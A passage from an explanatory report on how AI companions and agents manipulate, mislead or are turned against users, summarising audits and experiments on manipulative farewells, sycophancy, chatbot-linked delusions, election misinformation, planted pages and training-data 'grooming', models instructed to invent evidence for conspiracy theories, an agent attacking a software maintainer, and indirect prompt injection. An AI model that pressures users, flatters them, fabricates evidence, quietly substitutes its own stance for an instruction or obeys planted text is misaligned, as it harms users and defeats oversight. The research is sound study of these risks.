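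PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of goodbyes, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.ai to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the other five apps. Including Flourish would lower it to 31%.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. For each tactic, the table gives an example and the share of these replies that used it. The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies combined tactics. The last three columns come from experiments with human participants.

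| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Wish to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A plain goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
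| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint | Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | Carries on as if the user had not said it | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The audit doesn't show who is responsible for these lines. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.ai, the researchers talked to popular characters, and Character.ai advertises that its users create its characters. Grabbing someone by the arm also reads like a line from a romance novel. So the tactic could come from the operator's instructions, from whoever wrote the character, or from fiction in the training data. De Freitas and colleagues take Flourish's clean record as support for the idea that design intent matters. That's plausible, but Flourish is only one app, and as a wellness app it differs from the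 others in more than design intent. It does show that a companion app can let users leave without pressuring them to stay.

### Why people stay

To test whether the tactics work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Each participant then said goodbye and received either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative ones. They could leave immediately by pressing a prominent button or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

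People stayed longer after each of the five tactics than after the neutral reply, and they sent more messages and wrote more words. The abstract gives the effect as "up to 14×", but the paper's table shows nearly 16 times as many messages after the fear-of-missing-out reply as after the neutral one. The ratio is so large because the neutral group sent almost no messages. People who got the fear-of-missing-out reply also stayed about six times as long, or 82 seconds longer.

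Some of that extra time is spent simply answering. If Jessie has one more thing to say, the natural reply is "Sure, what is it?", which restarts the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that in three quarters of them the participant repeated that they wanted to leave. About 43% of participants answered politely. One person whom Jessie had just "grabbed" by the arm offered to come back after eight o'clock. People seem to stay as polite as they would when leaving a person, even when they know there is no one to offend.

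Participants also rated how angry, curious, guilty and entertained they had felt right after the reply. The researchers then used mediation analysis to check whether a tactic changed a feeling and whether people with more of that feeling stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity explained part of the effect of the fear-of-missing-out reply. Anger was linked to more messages and words but not to more time, which fits short retorts such as "Are you threatening me?" Guilt and enjoyment explained none of the effects. These results are weaker than the main ones because people rated their feelings only after the whole chat and may have inferred them from what they had done. De Freitas and colleagues also acknowledge that a quarter of an hour with a stranger is a poor test of guilt.

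In a further experiment with 1,160 people, it made no difference whether the earlier chat had lasted five minutes or fifteen. The fear-of-missing-out reply again raised curiosity, from about 51 to 68 on a 100-point scale, and people stayed even though it did not change how much they expected to enjoy the chat.

The operator also risks annoying its customers. Another 1,137 people each read one of the exchanges, set in an imaginary app, and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. Restraint, neglect and pressure to respond all raised those ratings. The neglect and restraint replies also roughly doubled people's agreement that the company deserved to be sued, though from a low base. The fear-of-missing-out reply, which had held people longest, did not detectably worsen any of these measures. Participants rated all five replies, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral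 one, so the researchers' suggestion that such tactics escape notice isn't quite right. People noticed the fear-of-missing-out tactic but apparently didn't mind it much.

An operator that tested different farewells and kept the one that held people longest without drawing complaints would probably choose the curiosity hook. The largest harm these experiments measured was a lost minute and a half, which is small. We also can't learn much from them about people who have talked to the same companion for a year and might find "I need you" much harder to ignore.

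### Agreement

Begging is easy to recognise and tends to irritate people, whereas agreement pleases them. General-purpose assistants agree with users as readily as companions do. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) examined what they call social sycophancy, in which a model affirms the user's actions or self-image as well as their opinions. For example, if a user writes "I think I did something wrong" and the model answers that they did what was right for them, it flatters the user even though it disagrees with what they wrote.

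The researchers tested 11 models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. On general requests for advice, human advisers endorsed the person's actions or plans 39% of the time. The paper reports that the models' rate was 48% higher. Its chart labels this figure as a difference from the human rate, which suggests that it means percentage points and that the models' rate was about 87%. That rate counts only replies that clearly approved or disapproved, and the typical model gave a clear verdict on fewer than a third of the requests. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had ruled against all of these posters, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. When people described plainly harmful acts, such as copying a supervisor's signature onto a document, the models endorsed the act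 47% of the time.

Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested how this affects people. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel where the forum had found the writer at fault, then read a reply that either backed them or told them they were wrong. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight turns with a model that the researchers had set up to be either sycophantic or critical.

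People whom the model had backed felt more in the right, by 1.5 to 2 points on a seven-point scale for the imagined quarrels and about 1 point for the real ones. They were also less willing to apologise or put things right, by 1 to 1.5 points for the imagined quarrels and half a point for the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those the model had criticised apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those it had backed. This may be partly because the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

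Two other results matter for AI companions and the laws about them. A warm, human style affected people's judgement of the quarrel no more than a flat, mechanical one, so the effect came from the agreement rather than the friendliness. People trusted the reply less when told it came from an AI than when they thought a person had written it, but it changed their view of the quarrel just as much.

Participants also rated the sycophantic model's answers 9% to 15% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to return to it. Some called it "objective" or "honest" when it had only repeated their own view.

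The main weakness is the lack of a neutral condition. Cheng and colleagues left one out because people often took neutral replies as approval, but without it, the gap could come partly from criticism making people humbler, not only from flattery making them surer of themselves. In the real conflicts, no one had judged who was at fault, so some participants were probably in the right, and a model that told them so did them no harm. The live experiment also measured what people intended to do, and some who meant to apologise will not have done so.

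### How often it happens in ordinary use

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this kind of influence in 1.5 million real conversations that users had with Claude during one week of December 2025. Several of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, other Claude models read the conversations and rated each one from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that it would distort the user's beliefs about reality, replace the user's value judgements with the model's, or lead the user to hand over decisions that depend on their values. The researchers call this disempowerment potential. They also looked for signs that harm had followed, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message.

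| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 2,100 | none found |
| Actions | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

The last column also includes conversations with only moderate potential, so for actions, signs of harm are slightly more common than severe potential. Mild cases were much more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each risk, according to Anthropic's summary of the study. The rates also depend heavily on the subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

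In the typical severe case, users asked Claude "am I wrong?" or "what should I say?" over dozens of exchanges and it answered, whereas the companion tries to stop its user from leaving. In one pattern, Claude wrote romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. Some users sent such messages, regretted them at once and wrote back that "it wasn't me". Anthropic emphasises that these users weren't passively manipulated, because they sought the verdicts and scripts themselves. That fairly describes how the conversations began, but people who ask whether their partner is a narcissist want to know the truth, which they can't learn from a confident diagnosis based on one side of the story.

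In more than 500,000 rated conversations, users gave a thumbs-up more often to those with moderate or severe potential than to others. Approval was below average when users had acted on Claude's advice or judgement and showed signs of regret, but above average when they had adopted a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. An operator that relies on satisfaction ratings will therefore miss users who haven't realised that its product misled them.

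These rates are rough. Claude was judging conversations with Claude, and although its ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, the scale has only four levels. The researchers saw single conversations and not what happened afterwards, so they probably missed many cases of later regret. Even so, a severe rate below 1 in 1,000 helps put the alarming individual stories in context. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, even at these low rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would still have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort someone's beliefs.

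### Delusions

In some of the severe cases, Claude answered claims of surveillance or divine identity with "CONFIRMED", and the user then made a larger claim. Press reports describe people whose lives were severely disrupted in this way. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) describes an accountant with no history of mental illness who began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe. He followed the chatbot's advice to take more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

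*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) is the largest clinical collection of accounts so far. It covers 185 accounts sent to the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe a chatbot has harmed them or someone close to them. About half came from the affected person and half from relatives, partners or friends. Clinicians found descriptions consistent with delusions in 102 accounts, and in 50 of these the chatbot had reportedly validated the beliefs. Grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones, and the most frequent theme was that the AI was conscious. A third of all the accounts mentioned a relationship breaking down, a sixth mentioned losing a job, and four described a suicide.

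These accounts show that such episodes happen and suggest what clinicians could ask about. They can't show how common the episodes are, because everyone in the sample had come forward to report harm. They also can't show that the chatbot caused them. A person who is becoming psychotic may sleep badly, withdraw from friends and talk to a chatbot all night, so heavy use can be an early symptom. ChatGPT alone has about 900 million weekly users, and many of them would fall ill in any year without it. More than half of the people who wrote about themselves already had a psychiatric diagnosis, though only 8% had a psychotic disorder. The count of delusions is also uncertain, because the clinicians agreed only moderately on who had them. Most of the harm began in the middle of 2025, shortly after OpenAI admitted that an update had made its GPT-4o model too sycophantic, but chatbot use was also growing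 then. Morrin and colleagues make most of these points and call their findings a preliminary signal.

Chat logs are better evidence than memories because they show the order in which an idea grew and who added what to it. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined 391,000 messages from 19 people. Nine of the logs included pseudoscientific theories, such as faster-than-light travel, and nine included discussions of whether the AI was sentient. Half of the 4,761 conversations had 14 messages or fewer, but the average was about 82, so a small number must have been extremely long. The logs lack a comparison with people who talked to a chatbot just as much and stayed well.

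Researchers cannot ethically try to make volunteers delusional, so the controlled studies from 2026 use harmless topics or simulated people. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports an online experiment in which participants tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to an AI agent. The default replies of a popular chatbot had much the same effect as evidence chosen to confirm participants' guesses. In both cases, participants became more confident but got no closer to the right answer.

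*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* uses a simulation of a perfectly rational person, who updates their beliefs by Bayes' rule, and finds that even this person can spiral into a false belief. The rule can be written as:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if the idea is true ÷ chance of it if the idea is false)

Suppose a user thinks the odds that an idea is true are 1 to 1,000, and believes the chatbot agrees with true ideas 80% of the time and false ones 40% of the time. If they treat each agreement as independent evidence, each one doubles the odds, so ten bring them to about even and twenty to about 1,000 to 1. The arithmetic is correct, but if the chatbot agrees with false ideas as often as true ones, the twenty agreements provide no evidence for the idea.

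These studies make it more believable that an agreeable chatbot can strengthen a false belief in someone who is not ill. But being too sure of a hidden rule is very different from believing that you live in a false universe, and a simulated person can't lose sleep or stop taking medication. Together, the studies and the logs make it likely that chatbots worsen some people's delusions, but it is unknown whether they cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well. "AI psychosis", the popular name for these episodes, is not an established diagnosis, and *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) discusses whether it should become one.

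### Relief from loneliness

De Freitas and colleagues also cite their own earlier finding that talking to an AI companion can relieve loneliness, mainly because people feel heard. The evidence includes a week-long study in which 314 people talked for 15 minutes a day with a companion built on GPT-4.

A week is too short to show whether people who feel less lonely now will see more or fewer friends a year later. The accounts that Morrin and colleagues collected don't settle this either. Companionship was the most common reason for using the chatbot, and more than half of the accounts mentioned social isolation, but people who are already lonely are more likely to seek a companion. In Sharma and colleagues' sample, most users who relied heavily on Claude had some human support, but with gaps. About a quarter had almost none, and without an AI companion they may often have nobody.

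The benefit is hard to separate from the risk because both depend on the user feeling heard. A companion that always takes its user's side would probably score well on feeling heard, just as the sycophantic model did well in Cheng and colleagues' ratings. Attachment also gives the operator power over its users, whether or not the operator wants to use it. When Replika removed erotic role-play from its app, users reported something like grief.

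### Laws on companion chatbots

California's companion-chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. Operators must tell users that they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. They must also have a procedure for conversations about suicide and self-harm, and publish it. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break. People injured by a violation can sue.

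The law addresses some of the most serious risks but doesn't cover most of the conduct in this section. It doesn't stop an AI companion from pleading with an adult who is trying to log off. The disclosure rule will probably do little about sycophancy, since replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiment swayed people just as much when they knew the replies came from an AI.

China's rules on human-like AI services came into force on 15 July 2026. The draft that the country's internet regulator published in December 2025 required providers to look for signs of emotional dependence and intervene, remind users to pause after two hours of continuous use, and let them leave without obstruction. An agent that says "No, you're not going" to a user who is trying to leave would seem to break that last requirement, but it is less clear whether "one more thing" would. To look for dependence, a provider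 has to monitor its users' moods, and it could use the same information to keep them talking.

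## How agents pass on and publish false information

In a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, two in five Americans said they had used AI tools to look for information about the November 2026 midterm elections. Some of them probably got a wrong deadline, like the voter in the earlier example whose agent misread an old web page.

An agent can pass a falsehood to a user because it made a mistake or trusted a poor source, because an outsider published false material for agents to find, or because the operator told it to mislead people.

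### Wrong answers to voters

Forum AI, a start-up that evaluates AI models, put election questions to eight models. Almost 40% of the answers contained at least one factual error, according to the news agency AFP. The models did worse on questions about how to vote than on questions about the candidates. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash told a Pennsylvania voter that the last day to request a postal ballot was election day, 3 November. The real deadline was a week earlier. Anthropic's Claude confused a North Carolina congressman with someone else and called him a former school superintendent. Forum AI also found hundreds of cases in which the models attributed statements to candidates, officials and observers who had not made them.

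The 40% figure is hard to judge because, as Infobae's *Casi el 40% de las respuestas de chatbots sobre las elecciones* (2026) points out, AFP did not report how many questions Forum AI asked or how it scored the answers. In an earlier Forum AI study, from May, 36% of answers about elections contained an error. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that the company graded those answers with its own AI model, built with advice from experts. Forum AI's chief executive said that model makers are "essentially grading their own homework". The complaint is fair, but outsiders also need to be able to check Forum AI's grading. Anthropic asked to see the data.

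"At least one error" is also a strict test for a long answer. Suppose an answer makes 25 factual claims, and each has a 98% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance of at least one mistake is

1 − 0.98²⁵ ≈ 0.40

A model that gets 49 claims out of 50 right could therefore produce Forum AI's headline figure.

The nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) got much lower figures when it put real voters' questions to seven chatbots. In its October data, 5.1% of answers contained a clear factual error, according to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). Answers about how to vote were again worse, with 13.9% outdated or inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, turn up on the wrong day or skip a required step.

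IFPG found that accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Microsoft's Copilot one in four and ChatGPT one in ten. Anthropic objected that IFPG had run part of the test through the programming interface that developers use, where some of Claude's safeguards may have been off. IFPG replied that it had got similar results from the public website.

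CyberScoop reports that a nonprofit collected nearly a thousand answers from Google's AI and ChatGPT in six swing states. In 2025, 6.9% of Google's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's contained errors, but a follow-up in three of the states in 2026 found none. States United's *AI and Elections* reports the same drop to zero but adds that accurate answers were often incomplete. The chatbots directed people to their state's official election website less than half the time. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD) in London, found that 29% of the answers to its general questions in English were inaccurate or incomplete.

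These rates run from zero to almost 40% because the tests used different questions, models and definitions of an error. IFPG's 5.9%, or about one in seventeen answers on how to vote, is probably the most useful figure for a voter, since it counts only mistakes that could make someone lose their vote.

### A fake accusation in Texas

Agents have a harder time with a story that is a few hours old than with election deadlines, which are listed in official sources. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexual misconduct. The accusation was unfounded and the video was probably AI-generated. More than 850,000 people viewed it within a day, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. X then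 suspended the account that posted it. The social network analysts Graphika and other researchers connected the video to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group known for fake whistleblowers.

The next morning NewsGuard, a company that monitors online falsehoods, asked several AI tools whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and AI Overview, the summary Google shows above search results, all repeated the false claim. AI Overview cited pages that did not mention the accusation.

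AFP tried again after fact-checkers had widely debunked the video, and this time the tools cited the fact-checkers. Google said its systems had quickly updated. Microsoft said little reliable information had been available when NewsGuard asked. That may explain why Copilot found nothing to contradict the claim, but not why Google's summary attached irrelevant citations. A tool that finds no reliable report of an accusation can tell the user so.

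The correction helped people who asked later, but Texans were already voting when the tools gave the false answer. Nobody has reported how many people asked about Talarico that morning, so the effect on the election is unknown and may have been tiny compared with the video's.

Publishing a correction does not always fix models' answers. In August, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) found that several models gave it misinformation about false claims both before and after the charity had written about those claims.

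Chatbots did better over a wider set of stories. NewsGuard and NPR wrote 30 questions based on false stories that China, Iran and Russia had spread between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that every chatbot rejected that premise, and that on average they debunked the false stories about three-quarters of the time. Traditional search engines left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did, and AI summaries in search results did worse still. People who switch from a chatbot to a traditional search engine may therefore be no better informed.

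Chatbots can avoid repeating a recent false claim by refusing to answer, but they now do so less often. In NewsGuard's tests, ten leading chatbots refused 31% of questions about current false claims in August 2024 and none a year later, after their makers had added live web search. Over the same period, the share of answers that repeated a false claim roughly doubled to 35%, according to The Decoder's *Leading AI chatbots are now twice as likely to spread false information*. Refusing to answer avoids giving the user false information, but it may also leave a false claim they have already seen uncorrected.

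### Pages written for agents to find

Web search gives outsiders a way to influence an agent's answers without touching the agent. The usual method has four steps:

1. The agent turns the user's question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of matching pages.
3. Software picks the passages that seem to fit best and gives them to the model along with the question.
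4. The model writes an answer from those passages and from what it learned in training, often adding links.

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for pages, ranks them, and gives selected passages to the model. Someone who plants pages for agents to retrieve needs them to rank high enough for their passages to be selected. The model then receives the planted text in the same form as text from a newspaper, and it may have little information for judging who wrote either one.

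Planting false information is much easier on a subject that few people have written about. Suppose an agent reads ten passages before it answers. If the question is who won the last World Cup, thousands of ordinary pages compete for those ten places, and someone who plants 20 false pages is unlikely to get even one in. If the question is about a small-town scandal that the planter invented, no newspaper will have covered it, so the 20 false pages may be the only matches and fill all ten places. Their agreement with each other can also look like confirmation.

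Researchers call such a gap a data void. It tends to close once journalists notice the story and publish a rebuttal, as they did with the Talarico video, so a planted lie is most effective in its first hours. A lie too obscure for anyone to rebut can last much longer. Lawfare describes a slower version, in which a story spreads through fringe sites until AI systems that summarise the web reinforce it.

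Planters can also target a model's training data, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls "LLM grooming". They then have to wait for the next model and can't know how much of their material the developer will keep, whereas material planted for retrieval can work within hours. The Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin sites, could serve both purposes. In August 2025 NewsGuard asked ten chatbots about a remark the network had published, an invented quote in which the leader of Moldova's parliament compared his people to a flock of sheep. Six chatbots repeated it as fact. Blocking the network's sites would not be enough, because after Copilot stopped quoting them directly, it began to cite the network's posts on the Russian platform VK.

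Researchers at Demos, a British think tank, ran a larger test in 2026, described in Al Jazeera's *باحثون للجزيرة نت*. They took ten articles from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, which presents itself as a human rights organisation but which Demos considers part of the Storm-1516 campaign. They extracted 50 claims and turned them into 600 questions that an ordinary user might ask, in English, French and German. They then put the questions to five models and collected 3,000 answers.

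In 16.6% of the answers, the model helped the campaign by repeating a claim without a warning, presenting it as a legitimate point of view, or making the foundation seem more credible. In another 30.9%, it discussed the claims without saying that the source was misleading. In about 52%, it refused or rebutted the claims to varying degrees.

The 30.9% is hard to interpret. Those answers left out something the user needed to know, but an answer can omit the source and still leave the user doubting the claim. The 16.6% is clearer, though it is not a rate for everyday use, because every question started from one of the campaign's claims. It applies best to people who see one of these stories and ask an agent whether it is true.

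The models also differed a great deal. Grok 4.20 gave a full rebuttal in more than half of its answers. Gemini and Claude rebutted many claims but usually did not mention the Russian campaign. Mistral Small rarely exposed the material as misleading, and GPT-4.1 mini was the most likely to treat the foundation or its stories as credible, doing so in 12% of its answers. Miller, one of the Demos researchers, calls all five models "frontier" in *AI Manipulation*, but GPT-4.1 mini and Mistral Small are cheaper versions, and better ones were available. Operators still use cheap models, so the weak results matter for users even if they don't describe the best technology.

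The answers contained 437 different links to pages connected with the campaign. It is unclear whether Storm-1516 writes for agents on purpose. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the group may be aiming at human readers and benefiting from agents incidentally.

Many businesses write for agents on purpose. Demos counted more than 50 companies that sell "generative engine optimisation", which means making a client's pages more likely to appear in AI answers. Much of this is harmless. Miller told Al Jazeera that he sees nothing controversial in rewriting a website so that machines can understand it, but he objects to secretly manipulating Wikipedia or Reddit for a client. Agents rely on both sites, and anyone can contribute to them.

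Amateurs can plant falsehoods too. *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (Gray, 2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses how to feed false material to AI systems. Such groups once got a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies into DuckDuckGo's AI search summary. Almost anyone would check that claim, but fewer people would check an invented complaint about a local plumber, and there is far less writing about the plumber to contradict it.

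These pages contain false claims but no hidden instructions, so a careful agent could still protect its user by comparing sources, checking dates and saying when it has found only one account.

### Agents told to mislead

An operator writes the agent's standing instructions, so it doesn't need to plant pages. Costello and colleagues, who found that truth had no consistent persuasive advantage, tested what happens when those instructions require the model to mislead. Each of their 3,996 American participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then exchanged messages with a model, knowing it was an AI, that argued for or against the theory, and rated their belief again. By the paper's own automated fact-check, 91% of the theories were false.

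The researchers ran four experiments. The first used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, they told the ordinary version to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The fourth used four newer models. The instructions allowed the models to invent evidence in every experiment except the third.

| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change when arguing against it | False claims when arguing for it |
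|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, ordinary version | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference. The model tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations both with and without them. Debunking produced large changes more often than promotion did. In the first experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model argued against their theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

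A model could also succeed with relatively few false claims. Claude raised belief more than Gemini did, even though its share of false claims was less than half of Gemini's.

After the deception, the researchers told participants that the AI might have used fabricated information and had them talk to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which was given the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points after this correction, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. One participant who was unsure whether the government controls people with chemtrails went from 49 to 99 after talking to the misleading model, then down to 10 after the correction.

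This is encouraging, but few victims of a dishonest agent will get such a correction. Participants received it immediately, and it answered every false claim they had just heard and included an admission that someone had misled them. A newspaper's fact-check days later would have none of these advantages. The experiment shows that people will give up a belief they got from a chatbot ten minutes earlier, but not whether they would still do so after holding it for a month.

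The instruction to be accurate, though only a few lines long, cut the rise in belief by roughly two-thirds and left debunking about as effective as before. Part of the improvement came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the model stopped promoting the theory, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations.

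When the model still argued for the theory, its persuasive effect was 64% of ordinary GPT-4o's. It selected suggestive facts and left out the context, as the mattress seller in the earlier example did with the returned mattresses. Costello and colleagues call this paltering. A fact-checker who checks such an argument line by line may find nothing to correct.

The comparison is weaker because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the ordinary version or the one instructed to be accurate. They recruited a separate group for each experiment, and the group that talked to the accurate version was about eleven years younger on average than the other group. But age did not predict how easily people were persuaded, and debunking worked about equally well in both groups, so the instruction is still the most likely explanation for most of the difference.

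An instruction to be accurate protects users only if the operator is willing to include it. It suits an honest company that worries its sales agent might exaggerate, but an operator that wants to deceive people can delete it. To protect users from that kind of operator, the developer has to make the model itself resist deceiving them.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the fourth model in the last experiment, shows that this is possible. Researchers gave it the same instructions to promote conspiracy theories and also allowed it to invent evidence, but it tried to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and openly refused in 15.6%. Only 3.6% of its claims were false, and people's belief in the theory fell by 14 points. The other three models complied 88% to 97% of the time, so whether a user is protected depends on which model the operator chose, and the user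 may never learn which.

When an operator asked GPT-5.2 for a one-sided argument, it usually argued the opposite side without openly refusing. That is easy to welcome when the requested argument is for chemtrails, but a model could also misjudge a correct, unpopular claim and quietly argue against it. If the model refused openly, the operator would at least know that it had not followed the instruction.

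### False memories

A misleading agent can also affect what people remember reading. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then either received no AI help, read an honest or misleading summary, or discussed the article with an honest or misleading chatbot. Those who talked to the misleading chatbot had significantly more false memories.

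In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026), participants read articles about drug development, elections in Thailand and shoplifting in Britain. The chatbot, which ran on GPT-4o, mixed false details in with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions about whether particular points had appeared in the article, and five of the points were false. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points, remembered the fewest true ones, and had the least confidence in their memories overall.

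The paper's abstract states that the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that this increase was too small to rule out chance. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (2024), an experiment on witness interviews, suggests one reason why a conversation would do more than a summary. A chatbot can get the user to say a false detail and then agree with them, rather than stating it once as a summary does. In one exchange, the chatbot implied that the robbers had come by car, when they had arrived on foot. It then confirmed the witness's mistaken answer, repeated it and explained why it mattered.

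The size of the effect is uncertain because each group had only 36 people. Participants also answered right after a session about an article that meant little to them. They could not look at the article again, whereas someone who suspects an agent of misreporting a contract can open the contract. The parent in the mail example never read the emails, so the parent has no memory of them to rely on or for the agent to distort.

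### Agents that publish

In all these experiments, a falsehood that reached a user could spread further only if the user repeated it, and many people hesitate to do that. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and to say how likely they would be to share it. When the model had argued against the theory, the proportion who would publicly support it fell by about 24 percentage points. When Claude or Grok had argued for it, the proportion rose by less than 9 points, which could be due to chance, even though both models had raised belief by more than 20 points. People seem to be more careful about what they post than about what they believe, perhaps because a false post can embarrass them. The posts were hypothetical, however, and people might behave differently with real ones.

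An agent with its own account can post without a human checking the post first. AI systems already write much of the material that other AI systems may later retrieve. The Decoder reported that in 2024 NewsGuard identified 966 AI-generated news sites in 16 languages, many with bland names that made them look like ordinary newspapers. People set up such sites for their own purposes, so responsibility for them is fairly easy to assign.

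Some agents have targeted individuals. In February 2026 an agent posted an attack on a maintainer of matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. In August 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that agents had used fake identities to pressure a maintainer.

Readers can't tell from a hostile post or a set of false names how much a human was involved. The owner may have dictated the attack, or may have told the agent to get its code accepted and stand up for itself without foreseeing what it would do, or the agent may have had only an ordinary programming task. The result could read the same in each case, and an agent that posts in the first person will sound independent even if its owner wrote every word.

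The agent's standing instructions, the owner's messages to it, and a dated record of its actions could settle whether the owner ordered the attack. The owner's later account is weaker evidence, because someone who ordered an attack has an obvious reason to blame the software. Even if the records showed no such order, the owner would still bear some responsibility for giving an agent the means to publish and then not watching it.

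Such an attack may also last longer than the lie about Talarico. Journalists covering the Senate race rebutted the video within days, but hardly anyone writes about the people who maintain a charting library. An employer's agent that looks up a maintainer's name may find the hostile post among a handful of results, with nothing to contradict it.

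## How planted text, memories and tools turn an agent against its user

Hidden instructions can do more damage than false pages, because the agent may follow them as if its user had given them. Computer scientists call this indirect prompt injection. A prompt is the text that a model receives, and the attack is indirect because the attacker leaves text where the agent will read it instead of talking to the agent. An agent that follows the instructions uses its access to the user's mail, files and money on the attacker's behalf.

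### Why a model can't reliably separate instructions from data

An ordinary program keeps commands and data apart. If someone saves a contact under the name "Delete everything", the address book displays the name and deletes nothing, because a programmer decided that this field holds a name. A language model has no such fields. Software splits the operator's standing instructions, the user's request, the agent's notes and the email it has just opened into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives them to the model in one long sequence. The model uses the whole sequence to work out what to write next.

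Developers add markers to show where the user's message starts or a tool's output ends, and they train models to give some parts more weight than others. But the markers are tokens too, and the model learns the weighting from examples, without software to enforce it. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) therefore calls prompt injection a structural feature of these systems rather than a fixable bug. An operator can add the line "never follow instructions in emails", but that line is also text, and *The Stochastic Deputy* (Baig, Gillani and colleagues, 2026) argues that it competes with the attacker's text "on equal footing".

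Training does shift the balance, so "equal" is a little too strong. *ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) tested several models without added defences on AgentDojo, a set of 97 tasks in banking, travel and office work with 629 planted attacks. The attacks succeeded 47% of the time against GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and 8% of the time against Kimi K2.5, from 2026. But newer models weren't always more resistant, since the rate was 11% for the older Claude 3.5 Haiku and 51% for the newer Qwen3-Coder.

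An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text, because it has to follow some of them to do its job. A school may email a parent asking for a form back by Friday, and an online shop may ask a customer to type in a code it has just sent. The agent has to judge whether each instruction serves what the user asked for, and attackers write theirs to look as if they do.

### Text that the agent reads

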